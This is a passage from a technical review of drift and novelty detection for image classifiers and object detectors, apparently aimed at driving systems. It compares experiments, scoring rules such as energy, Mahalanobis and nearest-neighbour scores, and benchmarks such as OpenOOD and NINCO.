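An early image experiment shows how the pattern in which a new class arrives affects detection delay. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) trained a logistic regression model on nine of the ten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then gave the model a mixture that included the missing digit. Their detectors used only the model's confidence in its chosen digit, without access to the images or labels.

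Each stream had 100 batches of 20 images. The first 50 batches contained only known digits, and the missing digit could appear from batch 51 onwards. It arrived in one of eight patterns:

| Pattern | Share of the missing digit |
|---|---|
| Sudden, lasting | 25%, 50% or 100% from batch 51 to the end |
| Sudden, temporary | 50% or 100% for 15 batches, then none |
| Gradual | Rises by 5 percentage points per batch, to 50% or to 100% |
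| Slow | Rises by 5 percentage points every three batches |

Ackerman and colleagues ran each pattern 50 times for each of eight digits, leaving out 3 and 7 for technical reasons.

Before running the detectors, they demonstrated how false alarms accumulate in any monitor that tests its data repeatedly. They drew 100 random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and tested whether the mean differed from 0, using the first 20 numbers, then the first 21, and so on up to 100. The mean never changed, so every alarm was false. A single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time, but the 81 tests together gave at least one in 22.96% of 10,000 simulations.

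If the 81 tests had used separate data, the chance of at least one false alarm would have been 1 − 0.95^81, or 98.4%. Tests on growing samples share most of their data, so their results tend to agree and errors accumulate more slowly. Testing at a stricter level of 0.5% reduced false alarms to 3.6% of runs in this simulation. But the simulation stopped at 100 observations, while a deployed camera keeps running, and at any fixed level the chance of a false alarm keeps growing with the length of the stream.

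A change point model addresses this problem. After each new observation, it splits the history at every possible point, compares the data before and after each split, and keeps the largest difference. It raises an alarm if that difference exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises over time to keep the risk of a false alarm constant at each step. The model also estimates when the change began.

The version based on the Cramér-von Mises test, which responds to any change in distribution, gave false alarms in about 5% of streams, as intended. The version based on Student's t-test, which responds to a change in the mean, gave false alarms in about 10%. If the risk of a false alarm is constant over the 1,000 images before the change, these rates correspond to average run lengths of about 19,500 and 9,500 images. Two naive tests that did not account for the repetition had far higher false alarm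 rates, and one of them almost always raised its alarm before the new digit appeared.

Detection delays were longest when the new digit arrived gradually or made up only 25% of the stream, and shortest when it suddenly replaced all the others. The detectors were most likely to miss the change when the new digit made up 25% of the stream permanently or 50% temporarily. Even 25% is a high proportion for a new class on a road, so the same methods would probably take much longer to detect one there.

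Ackerman and colleagues also tried to find the images responsible for an alarm. They looked for confidence values that had become unusually common since the estimated change and selected up to ten images with such values. In many settings, at least 60% of the selected images showed the missing digit. Requiring at least one such image before raising the alarm lengthened the delay.

The model was sometimes more confident about the unseen digit than about familiar ones. A monitor that flags only low confidence would miss those images, but a test for any change in the distribution of confidence values can still detect them. Digits are a far easier case than road scenes, though, and logistic regression is much simpler than a modern detector.

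The scoring also suits a maintenance team better than a driver. Ackerman and colleagues compared detectors using a penalty of 1,000 for a false alarm and 250 for a missed change, with smaller penalties for delay. That makes sense if every alarm triggers expensive retraining, but on a road, a missed object can do more harm than an unnecessary warning.

### One error score for drift alarms and flags

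Komorniczak tested both uses of the autoencoder's error (drift alarms and flags) on 1,950 synthetic streams. Each stream had 40,000 samples, split into 200 equal chunks, and each sample was a row of 50 numbers. The streams began with two known classes, and a separation setting from 1 to 3 controlled how far apart the classes were.

Of these streams, 1,800 tested drift detection. Each contained three, five or seven novel classes at a prevalence of 5%, 10%, 20% or 30%, and up to four shifts in the known classes. The other 150 tested flagging and contained five, seven or nine novel classes at a prevalence of 20%.

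The method needs two copies of the autoencoder. After each drift alarm, it retrains one copy on the latest chunk to detect the next change. The retrained copy may then reconstruct the new class well, which would make it useless for flagging that class. The other copy therefore stays unchanged until someone confirms the new class and asks for an update.

Each alarm also empties the buffer of 1,000 reference errors. The buffer takes five chunks to refill, and the method runs no drift test in the meantime. A class that first appears during those five chunks enters the reference set and becomes harder to detect, although the flagging copy can still mark its members.

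Komorniczak counts both shifts and new classes as events and measures three kinds of error. D1 is the average distance from each alarm to the nearest event, so it is high when many alarms are false. D2 is the average distance from each event to the nearest alarm, so it is high when the detector misses events. R compares the number of events with the number of alarms and is 0 when they are equal. It can be written as

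R = | events / alarms − 1 |

Too many alarms can raise R only to 1, while too few can raise it much higher.

The table below shows the results for streams with seven novel classes. In each cell, the first number is for classes that lie close together (separation 1) and the second is for classes that lie far apart (separation 3). One chunk is 200 objects.

| Detector | D1, chunks | D2, chunks | D2, objects | R |
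|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder error | 3.9 / 2.1 | 11.8 / 3.7 | 2,350 / 740 | 0.80 / 0.19 |
| PADD (outputs of a neural network) | 5.5 / 4.5 | 4.0 / 2.7 | 810 / 540 | 0.56 / 0.49 |
| MD3 (objects near the decision boundary) | 5.6 / 2.4 | 5.4 / 5.0 | 1,080 / 1,000 | 0.21 / 0.30 |
| D3 (old-against-new classifier) | 6.3 / 6.0 | 8.8 / 6.6 | 1,760 / 1,310 | 0.29 / 0.34 |
| KS test on the mean feature value | 6.1 / 4.8 | 9.1 / 9.0 | 1,810 / 1,790 | 0.29 / 0.33 |
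| OCDD (outlier count) | 5.1 / 3.6 | 25.7 / 11.4 | 5,150 / 2,290 | 1.93 / 0.73 |
| CDDD (distance between centroids) | 2.6 / 1.5 | 17.6 / 14.5 | 3,520 / 2,910 | 2.56 / 1.77 |

D2 can differ greatly from the real detection delay. If a class arrives in chunk 100 and the detector raises a false alarm in chunk 98 and a correct one in chunk 110, D2 is two chunks, while the real delay is ten.

A detector can therefore get a good D2 by raising alarms often. PADD's R of 0.49 suggests that it raised roughly twice as many alarms as there were events. The streams in the table had nine events on average, so PADD would have raised about 18 alarms per stream, or one every 11 chunks. If a detector raised alarms at that rate without looking at the data, the nearest alarm to a randomly timed event would be about 2.8 chunks away on average, almost the same as PADD's 2.7.

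D1 provides a check on this, because alarms at random times would be about 5.6 chunks from the nearest of nine evenly spaced events in 200 chunks. PADD, D3 and the KS test did little or no better than that, while the autoencoder's alarms were much closer to events when the classes lay far apart. Its D2 of 3.7 chunks in that case was also better than the 5.6 that nine evenly spaced alarms would achieve. When the classes lay close together, its D2 rose to 11.8, probably because it missed many new classes.

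D3 and OCDD were weak partly because of their settings. Komorniczak gave D3 a threshold of 0.8. If this applies to AUROC, as in D3's usual design, a novel class would need a prevalence of 60% to reach it, twice the highest in the experiment. OCDD had an outlier threshold of 75%, which it could reach at 30% prevalence only by also rejecting about 64% of known objects. Both detectors could still respond to shifts in the known classes, because those shifts change many more objects at once.

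Komorniczak found that shifts were generally easier to detect than new classes, and that new classes became easier to detect as their prevalence rose. CDDD had the lowest D1 because it raised few alarms, mostly at real shifts, but it failed to detect the new classes. Across all the streams, the autoencoder ranked second on D1 and third on D2, and tied with MD3 for the best R. The table averages results over all four prevalences, so it has no separate figure for 5%.

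### What the flags add

The flagging experiment treats known objects as the positive class, so "recall" is the share of known objects that the method accepts, and "specificity" is the share of novel objects that it flags. The table gives the results for five novel classes in more familiar terms, at separations of 1, 2 and 3.

| Method | Novel objects flagged | Known objects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
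| Autoencoder error | 42% / 73% / 92% | 19% / 18% / 16% |
| ECSMiner | 47% / 93% / 99.6% | 27% / 34% / 31% |
| MINAS | 6% / 33% / 80% | 3% / 3% / 3% |
| One-class model | 73% / 95% / 99% | 55% / 52% / 52% |
| Classifier confidence below 0.9 | 47% / 58% / 58% | 31% / 10% / 3% |

The one-class model flags nearly all novel objects at the larger class separations, but it also flags half of the known ones, largely because its settings allow it to leave up to half of the training data outside the region it accepts. MINAS rarely flags a known object, but it misses most novel ones unless the classes are far apart.

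Classifier confidence gets little better at detecting novel objects between separations 2 and 3. At the largest separation, the classifier is still at least 90% confident about 42% of the novel objects, because an object can be far from every known class and still be deep inside the region that the classifier assigns to one of them.

The autoencoder and ECSMiner had the highest overall averages of the two kinds of accuracy, with no statistically significant difference between them. None of the methods learned from the stream after the first chunk, so the experiment did not measure the delay from the clustering step in ECSMiner or MINAS. It also tested only one prevalence of the new class. At the largest separation, 59% of the autoencoder's flags would be correct at a prevalence of 20%, but only about 0.6% at a prevalence of 0.1%.

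On these figures, when the new class makes up 20% of the stream and separation is largest, the autoencoder flags its first novel object after five or six objects on average. Its drift alarm takes far longer, but the two times are not really comparable. The autoencoder also flags one known object in six, so a single flag is weak evidence of a new class.

Counting the flags would give a clearer signal. A chunk of 200 known objects produces about 31 false flags, give or take five. With 20% novel objects, the count rises to about 62, so an operator could recognise the change from a single chunk. With 5%, it rises only to 39, which is within ordinary fluctuation. This calculation assumes independent errors, but it illustrates how much the delay depends on how a system uses the same scores.

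The results may be somewhat optimistic, because Komorniczak tuned every method on the streams under study. A developer can't do that for a class nobody has seen yet. All the changes in the streams were sudden, too. A new type of delivery robot would probably spread through a city over months, and a detector that keeps updating its reference set could add the robots to that set before it raised an alarm. Komorniczak leaves gradual changes and images to future work.

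### Telling a new class from blurred images

In image streams, blur, fog and low light can also resemble novelty to a detector. Shang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *Novelty-aware concept drift detection for neural networks*, try to distinguish such changes in conditions from novel classes. They assume that a novel class affects only some objects, while a change in conditions affects nearly all of them. If so, removing the most unusual objects should remove the effect of a novel class but not that of blur.

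Their method uses the activations in a hidden layer of the network. For each class that the network predicts, it averages the activations from training and multiplies the strongest averages, by 2 by default, to get a reference point. It then scores each image by its distance from the reference point for its predicted class. The authors expect novel objects to lie further away than known ones.

The method then runs up to two KS tests. The first leaves out the largest distances, for example the top 20%, and compares the rest with the corresponding part of the training data. If they differ, the method reports drift. Otherwise, the second test compares the full sets, and the method reports novelty if those differ.

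Shang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They simulated drift by blurring the images and novelty by adding 20 to 40 images from classes the network had not learned. The method detected novelty better as the number of new images grew. In their timing tests, it was about 100 times faster than the four distribution tests they compared it with, mainly because it works with one number per image.

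Because of the order of the two tests, the method can miss a new class that appears at the same time as drift. If deer appear on the road just as fog sets in, the fog makes the first test significant, and the method reports drift and no novelty without running the second test. The method could also report a weak blur as a new class if the first test, which uses fewer objects, missed the blur and the second detected it.

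Choosing how many objects to leave out is also difficult. Shang and colleagues recommend basing the cut-off on the expected share of novel objects, which an operator rarely knows. Repeated testing also increases the chance of a false alarm. With ten predicted classes, each tested at the 5% level, about 40% of windows would give at least one false alarm even if nothing had changed and the tests were independent.

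The experiment gives the detector ready-made batches, so it doesn't measure how long detection takes after a new class arrives. It also compares the method only with other distribution tests, not with one that flags individual images.

*CONCLAD* (Rios, Ndiour and colleagues, 2024) tests flagging on a series of unlabelled image pools, each containing one or more new classes. Two thirds of the images in each pool belong to classes the model already knows. The method measures how badly each known class can reconstruct an image's features, sends a small number of ambiguous images to a person for labelling, and updates itself. It should stop flagging a class as new once it has learned it.

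Rios and colleagues tried two image networks. With one of them, they report an average AUROC of 99.3% on satellite images, 96.0% on a subset of ImageNet, 80.6% on CIFAR-100 and 73.6% on plants. A person labelled about 0.6% of the pool for the first two datasets and 1.25% for the others. The low result for plants fits the theory that classes resembling known ones are harder to detect. Because each pool arrives all at once, the AUROC does not measure how soon the method would have detected the new class in a continuous stream. The experiment also keeps the appearance of the known classes unchanged. Rios and colleagues leave to future work the problem that Shang and colleagues address, in which new classes appear alongside shifted known ones.

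*Concept drift detection in image data stream*, a December 2025 survey, groups drift detection methods for image streams by properties such as how they handle image features and which detection strategy they use. ASEADOS, in announcing the survey, calls it the first comprehensive review of such methods.

### Trials that measure delay

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set up the SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) to develop AI systems that adapt to unexpected situations. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes the programme's standard test, which consists of many trials that each begin with a series of normal tasks and then switch to tasks that contain a novelty.

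A trial counts as correctly detected if the system reports the novelty after the switch and raises no alarm before it. Detection delay is the number of novel tasks that pass before the report. The two measures should be read together because the delay excludes trials in which the system did not detect the novelty. For example, a system that detects the novelty in 40 of 100 trials after an average of two tasks would have a shorter delay than one that detects it in 90 trials after an average of five, but perhaps only because it misses the less obvious cases. The same caution applies to the MNIST experiment, where Ackerman and colleagues calculated delay only for streams with a correct detection.

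Gamage and colleagues applied this type of trial to a version of the video game Angry Birds, with eight kinds of novelty in five physical situations. They compared 11 software agents with human players and found that people detected the novelties better and faster. However, we can learn little about visual recognition from this result, because the novelty in each trial changed the solution to the task, so an agent could detect it by noticing that its usual shot no longer worked. In traffic, the equivalent would be to discover a new kind of obstacle by hitting it. Gamage and colleagues acknowledge that this makes detection trivial and suggest testing it in separate trials where the old solution still works.

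*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison much closer to the choice between pooling and flagging. The researchers trained agents in simple games and simulated control tasks, then changed the environment, for example by adding lava to a grid world or making the cars in an Atari game invisible. Each agent had a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next.

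Their method checks each step separately. It measures surprise as the difference between the model's estimate of the current state after the latest image and its prediction from past events alone. It flags the step when the surprise exceeds a limit calculated from the same model, so nobody has to choose a threshold in advance.

Zollicoffer and colleagues compared their step-by-step method with RIQN, an established method that also predicts the next observation but adds up its prediction errors with CUSUM. Both methods processed the same recorded episodes, 300 for each altered environment. They report that their method performed better, and note that RIQN needs a threshold and a drift setting that can vary between environments.

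Even so, the experiment doesn't show that flagging is generally better than pooling, because the two methods also calculate their scores differently. To separate the effect of pooling from the quality of the score, an experiment would have to apply both a threshold and CUSUM to the same score, with the same average run length. The new method might do even better if it added up its own scores with CUSUM. This is the only image experiment described here that runs both approaches on the same stream. Shang and colleagues test only drift detectors, and Rios and colleagues test only flagging methods.

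## Labelled image benchmarks for flagging unknown objects

Researchers can test explicit novelty flagging without a data stream by showing a trained model images of known and unknown classes and checking whether a novelty score ranks the unknown ones higher. A monitor's ability to catch the first object of a new class, such as a deer, depends largely on the quality of this score.

### Five ways to score an image

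A classifier's earlier layers turn an image into a feature vector h, a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers, and the last layer computes the logits from h. Novelty scores use the logits, the features or both. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists about twenty formulas for these scores, most of them based on a few ideas.

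The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability:

s(x) = max_k p_k

A low value should suggest novelty, because a classifier tends to be less certain about an object that matches none of its classes well.

The energy score uses the logits before softmax normalises them:

E(x) = −T · ln Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

The temperature T scales the logits and is 1 in the example below. High energy suggests that the object is novel, because strong evidence for any known class lowers the energy, and a novel object should provide little evidence for any of them.

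The earlier example of a car and a deer with identical softmax outputs shows the difference:

| | Car | Deer |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 9, 7, 7 | 1, −1, −1 |
| Sum of exponentials | 10,296 | 3.45 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 8,103 / 10,296 = 0.79 | 2.72 / 3.45 = 0.79 |
| Energy | −ln 10,296 = −9.24 | −ln 3.45 = −1.24 |

An energy threshold of −5 would flag the deer and accept the car, which no softmax threshold can do. The energy score helps when a novel object's logits are all low, but ordinary training does not ensure this because it depends only on the softmax probabilities.

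Mahalanobis distance works with the features. It measures how far h lies from the mean μ_c of the nearest class, relative to the usual spread of the training features, which the covariance matrix Σ describes:

d(x) = min_c (h − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)ᵀ

The squared Mahalanobis distance, d, should help flag novel objects because a classifier gathers the images of each class into a cluster, and a novel object should fall outside all of them. The distance uses a covariance matrix to account for features varying by different amounts. A deviation of 2 adds only 1 to d along a direction in which known cars have a standard deviation of 2, but it adds 16 where the standard deviation is 0.5.

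A nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters. It measures the distance from h to the k-th closest feature vector in the training set, which should be small for a known object. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) uses the fifth-closest vector, after scaling all vectors to the same length. The monitor must keep the training vectors in memory and search them for each input.

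Outlier exposure changes the training instead of the score. The developer adds a second set of images, D_out, that belong to none of the known classes, and trains the model to be undecided about them:

L = E_in[ CE(f(x), y) ] + α · E_out[ CE(f(x′), uniform) ]

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, and α sets the weight of the second term. For the deer above, with probabilities of 79%, 11% and 11%, the second term is 1.57. Its minimum is ln 3, or 1.10, when all three classes have a probability of one third. After such training, the maximum softmax probability should be low for unknown objects in general, provided they have something in common with the examples.

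### How a benchmark is put together

For years nearly every research group chose its own test images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent pattern in the datasets they used. The OpenOOD benchmark supplies common datasets, code and a public leaderboard.

The benchmark's largest test uses ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, as the known set. The classifier learns from 1.2 million of these images, and another 45,000 serve as known test images. The unknown images come from five datasets whose classes are supposed to be absent from those 1,000. The benchmark computes the AUROC of the known test images against each unknown set and averages the results within two groups, near (hard) and far (easy). AUROC needs no threshold, so it can compare methods whose scores are on different scales.

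Many scores have settings that a developer must tune. Earlier work often tuned them on the test images, which makes results look better than they would be on an unseen class. OpenOOD v1.5 sets aside unknown classes for tuning. It also keeps the example outliers for training apart from the test classes. These overlapped in the first version, and Zhang and colleagues write that this had silently turned the task into ordinary classification.

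*OpenOOD* (2022), the first version, treats known images as the positive class, while v1.5 treats unknown images as positive. In v1.5, FPR95 is therefore the share of known images wrongly flagged at the threshold that flags 95% of unknown ones.

Benchmarks define "near" and "far" unknowns differently. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues sorted the unknown sets by content, counting photographs of other objects as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for that, so they sorted its unknown sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Part of the gap between near and far results on ImageNet therefore comes from the sorting itself. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) instead sorted the classes of ImageNet and the scene collection Places365 by their similarity in meaning to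 the training set. They found that a method's measured performance depends on the version of the benchmark.

### Results for near and far unknowns

The table gives the AUROC, in percent, that Zhang and colleagues measured for each of the five approaches. In each cell, the first number is for near unknowns and the second is for far unknowns. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
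|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 / 90.7 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 / 89.7 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 / 93.0 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 / 96.0 | 84.8 / 89.0 | not tested |

None of the roughly 40 methods in the full comparison is best in every setting. Energy outperforms softmax on far unknowns in all three tests, but never on near unknowns. The nearest-neighbour score does well on CIFAR-10 but falls below plain softmax on near unknowns when there are many classes. Mahalanobis distance does little better than chance on near unknowns in ImageNet-1K. Outlier exposure works best when the example outliers resemble the test images. On a fourth test, with CIFAR-100 as the known set, it reaches 88.3 on near unknowns, compared with 80.3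 for softmax. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between its training outliers and one of the two near sets.

Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give more recent figures on the same image sets. Their own score starts from a measure of diversity, the Vendi Score. For N feature vectors of equal length, the version they use for each class is

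VS = 1 / Σ_ij K_ij²

where K_ij is the cosine similarity of vectors i and j divided by N. It equals 1 if all the vectors are the same and N if they have nothing in common. The method adds the new image to the training vectors of each likely class and measures how much ln VS rises. It weights the rises by the classifier's probabilities and, where this helps, subtracts a similar figure for the training set as a whole. An image that fits its class adds little diversity, and a novel one should add more. To save time, the method keeps only the main direction of each class's features.

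These percentages are averages of their ImageNet-1K results over three networks. Under the convention of OpenOOD v1.5, whose protocol their experiments follow, FPR95 is the share of known images wrongly flagged as unknown.

| Method | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | FPR95, near | FPR95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 75.4 | 85.9 | 73 | 51 |
| Nearest neighbour | 67.0 | 87.2 | 75 | 39 |
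| RMDS++ (refined Mahalanobis) | 79.3 | 91.8 | 66 | 31 |
| Vendi Novelty Score | 80.7 | 93.7 | 62 | 24 |

A decade of work on scoring rules has clearly improved the detection of far unknowns, where the best method produces half as many false flags as the softmax baseline. Progress has been much slower on near unknowns, and catching 95% of them still means flagging 62% of the known images. For a model that knows dogs, horses and cattle, a deer is probably closer to a near unknown than a far one.

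These results call for some caution because Pasarkar and Dieng ran and tuned the rival methods themselves when testing their own. They used images of random noise to tune every method that has settings, and they acknowledge that these images may not represent what a system meets in use. On one of the three networks, a hybrid they built from RMDS++ slightly outperformed their own method, with an average AUROC of 88.4 against 87.5.

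The choice of network can matter more than the choice of scoring rule. ASH, which trims and rescales the features, had the best AUROC of any scoring rule in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet-1K test, at 78.2 for near unknowns and 95.7 for far ones. That test used ResNet-50, a convolutional network. In Pasarkar and Dieng's averages, which include two transformer networks, ASH falls to 59.3 and 64.0. Zhang and colleagues had already seen ASH weaken on transformers, and they suspect that most scoring rules suit the convolutional networks they were designed for. A developer would have to test a scoring rule on the network that will run in the vehicle.

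Computation time is rarely the obstacle. Pasarkar and Dieng report between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds per image for their score, including the classifier, and between 14 and 65 milliseconds for RMDS++. At 72 km/h, a vehicle covers 1.3 metres in 65 milliseconds. But they picked the best batch size for each method, and a camera delivers one frame at a time. The time per image in a large batch measures throughput, and a single frame may take longer to score.

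All these results come from tests in which known objects look as they did in training. OpenOOD v1.5 also has a full-spectrum version of the ImageNet tests, which adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known classes and counts them as known. On this version, the near AUROC of maximum softmax probability drops from 76.0 to 60.8, and that of most other methods falls by more than 10 points. Many of the scores evidently react to fog and blur as well as to new classes.

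Zhang and colleagues consider it a mistake to flag an image such as a blurry dog, because a person would not call the dog an unknown object. They are right if the flag is supposed to mean "novel class". The flag may still be useful as a warning, since the classifier's accuracy falls from 76% to 54% on the enlarged known set.

### Known objects among the unknown images

Benchmarks can mislabel images of known objects as unknown. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined the image sets that researchers commonly used as unknowns for ImageNet-1K. In some sets, more than half of the images contained an object from one of the 1,000 known classes. A monitor that correctly accepted these images as known received a lower score.

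The effect on AUROC is easy to work out. If a share c of the "unknown" images really show known objects, and these score like any other known image, a monitor with a true AUROC of A gets

(1 − c) · A + c / 2

With half of the images mislabelled, a true AUROC of 0.95 shrinks to 0.73, and even a perfect monitor can't exceed 0.75.

Mislabelled images can distort FPR95 far more, depending on the convention. Suppose a perfect monitor is tested on 100 "unknown" images, ten of which show known objects. To catch 95 of the 100, it must flag five of those ten, and a threshold low enough for that also flags about half of all known images, giving an FPR95 of about 50%. Under the other convention, in which the threshold accepts 95% of known images, its FPR95 would be 9.5%.

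Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO as a replacement and checked every image in it for known objects. NINCO is now one of the two near sets in OpenOOD. Even on these checked images, the Vendi Novelty Score reaches an AUROC of 86.2 with an FPR95 of 47%, so label errors are unlikely to be the main reason near unknowns are hard to detect.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a near-OOD benchmark whose unknown set included a class on which the model had been trained. The AUROC was 0.326 before the protocol corrected this error and 0.911 afterward. An AUROC well below 0.5 is itself a warning sign, because it means that the monitor usually scores the "unknown" images as more familiar than the known ones.

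### Whether a classifier learns what the monitor needs

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of score or dataset. A feature-based score measures whether an image produces unusual features, and a logit-based score measures whether the model is unsure which known label to give. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution. For example, training a model only to tell cars from trucks does not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from both.

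A small network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of images from those three classes correctly. When it was then shown dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because training had not required the network to separate the two animals. Mahalanobis distance distinguished dogs from images of the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

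To see how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images. A deployed monitor couldn't do this, because it would need examples of the unknown classes. Even this "oracle" made errors on hard unknown sets, and they call the remaining error irreducible. For unknown classes close to ImageNet's, that error was still over 5% with the largest network they tested, which was pre-trained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" is a little too strong, because a more flexible classifier might separate features that a linear one can't.

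A second part of the gap comes from features that are irrelevant to the new class. When Li and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distance using only the feature directions that were best for detecting a given unknown set, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. The directions that helped with one unknown set made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them before knowing what the novel objects will be.

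Logit-based scores have a different weakness. Many ImageNet photographs in the known set contain several objects from the class list, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, so the model appropriately has low confidence in any single label. When Li and colleagues compared only these images with an unknown set, logit-based scores had an AUROC of around 0.6. Across 14 networks, logit-based scores accepted on average more than 60% of unknown images at a threshold that accepted 95% of known ones.

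The usual remedies reportedly help only partly. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the unknown sets tested, but it cut the model's accuracy on altered pictures of known classes by over 10% because the training lowered its confidence too broadly. Adding an "unknown" class worked when the new objects resembled the examples of unknown objects used in training. For example, a model trained with keyboards and porcupines as known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown, recognised bottles and cans as unknown but not hamsters and mice.

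Another popular remedy is to measure uncertainty about the model's parameters, for instance by training several models and seeing where they disagree. This uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited training images of cars and trucks, it would vanish even though deer would still be a novel class.

Flagging images that are improbable under a density model of the known images can work worse when the model is accurate than when it is badly wrong. Li and colleagues demonstrate this with a one-dimensional example. Known inputs follow N(0,1) and novel ones N(2,1), as in the earlier examples with m = 2. A perfect model of the known inputs flags anything far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, flags whatever lies furthest to the right and reaches 0.92, the best possible. The wrong model does better because its error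 happens to point towards the novel inputs, and it is impossible to tell from the known data alone which direction that is.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* responds to this argument and calls its own finding complementary. Li and colleagues describe a gap between an oracle and any monitor trained on known classes, which would remain even on a clean benchmark. The mislabelled class caused a separate gap that a better protocol could close. Both gaps can contribute to the same low score, so a poor result on a near-OOD benchmark does not by itself show that the task is hopeless.

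Even a score that measures the wrong thing can be useful in practice if that thing usually occurs with the right one. The benchmark numbers support this. On iNaturalist, a far set of species photographs, the Vendi Novelty Score has an AUROC of 96.7. Li and colleagues accept that pre-training on many classes generally helps. Their argument is strongest for models with few classes, as in many driving systems, because training on so few does little to make the features capture anything else.

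They propose estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this probability depends on how likely the input is under the novel distribution, so the developer has to assume something about the novel objects. Fang and colleagues reached the same limit in their theorems. Li and colleagues name autonomous driving as a setting where the unknown objects differ each time.

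### From images to objects in a scene

Researchers still test these methods mainly on image classification. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes work on object detectors as relatively recent and names PASCAL VOC and the driving dataset BDD-100K as common datasets for it.

Dhamija and colleagues' open-set evaluation of 2020 measured how much unknown objects spoil a detector's output. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct. Their measure, wilderness impact, compares precision on images of known objects with precision after images of unknown objects join the test:

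wilderness impact = P_known / P_(known + unknown) − 1

If a detector draws 100 boxes on the known images and 90 are right, its precision is 0.90. If the unknown images add 20 boxes, all of them wrong, precision falls to 90/120, or 0.75, and the impact is 0.2. An unknown object that gets no box does not change the impact.

A monitor that scores boxes can't flag an object without one, which limits what even a very good score can achieve:

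share of unknown objects flagged = P(box) × P(flag | box)

Ilyas and colleagues' detector drew boxes around only 25.5% of the unusual objects in one set of road images, so even a perfect novelty score could flag no more than 25.5% of them. Flagging 95% of the boxed objects instead of 90% would raise the share of all unusual objects flagged by about one percentage point, whereas boxing half of the unusual objects would nearly double that share. The developer can get more boxes by lowering the detector's confidence threshold, but many of the new ones will contain only background.

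Montoya and colleagues point out that the standard benchmark for detectors also has known objects in its unknown images, although it assumes there are none. If a pedestrian stands next to the unknown object and the detector correctly labels the pedestrian with high confidence, the benchmark counts that box as an unknown object that the monitor failed to flag. Montoya and colleagues call for such images to be removed, and say that the overlap puts the validity of earlier results in question. Counting these correct detections as misses can make published scores too low, while the unboxed objects that drop out of the calculation can make them too high.

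#### Training a detector with unknowns in mind

Unknown-aware training tries to prepare the detector itself for unknown objects. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, describe two such methods by Du and colleagues. One extracts unknown objects from the training data, and the other generates artificial outliers in the network's feature space. Both train an additional branch of the network to output uncertainty estimates for these examples. Hashemi and colleagues object that neither method works on an already trained detector, which is what a developer usually has to monitor.

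The gain from training with artificial outliers may also be small. Zhang and colleagues tested VOS, which uses this method, on classifiers. On ImageNet-200, its AUROC was 82.5 for near unknowns and 91.0 for far ones, compared with 82.5 and 90.9 for the energy score without special training. Results could differ for detectors.

*Identifying Out-of-Distribution Samples in Real-Time for Safety-Critical 2D Object Detection* (2022) describes a related experiment with airborne objects. The researchers trained a detector on about 12,000 real objects and, as examples of unknown objects, 692 computer renderings of five 3D models pasted into real images. They tested it on 332 renderings of three other models. They recorded whether the detector flagged each unknown object, mistook it for a known object or mistook it for background. The standard benchmark does not count unknown objects mistaken for background.

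In one evaluation, all the unknown objects were renderings and all the known ones were photographed, so the detector could have learned to recognise renderings instead of novelty. Similarly, OpenOOD v1.5 excludes two older sets of unknown images because visible artefacts made them trivial to detect.

#### Watching the detector's inner layers

A monitor that uses the detector's internal activations doesn't depend on boxes. Hashemi and colleagues built one for PolyYolo, a detector trained on Cityscapes street scenes. They ran 500 training images through the network and recorded the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each neuron in a late layer. For a new image, the monitor computes the share of neurons whose values fall outside μ ± kσ, with k close to 2.

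It then compares this share with the shares for 100 calibration images. The p-value is the fraction of calibration images that look at least as unusual as the new one. Hashemi and colleagues raise an alarm when the p-value is below 5%, which should flag roughly one ordinary image in 20.

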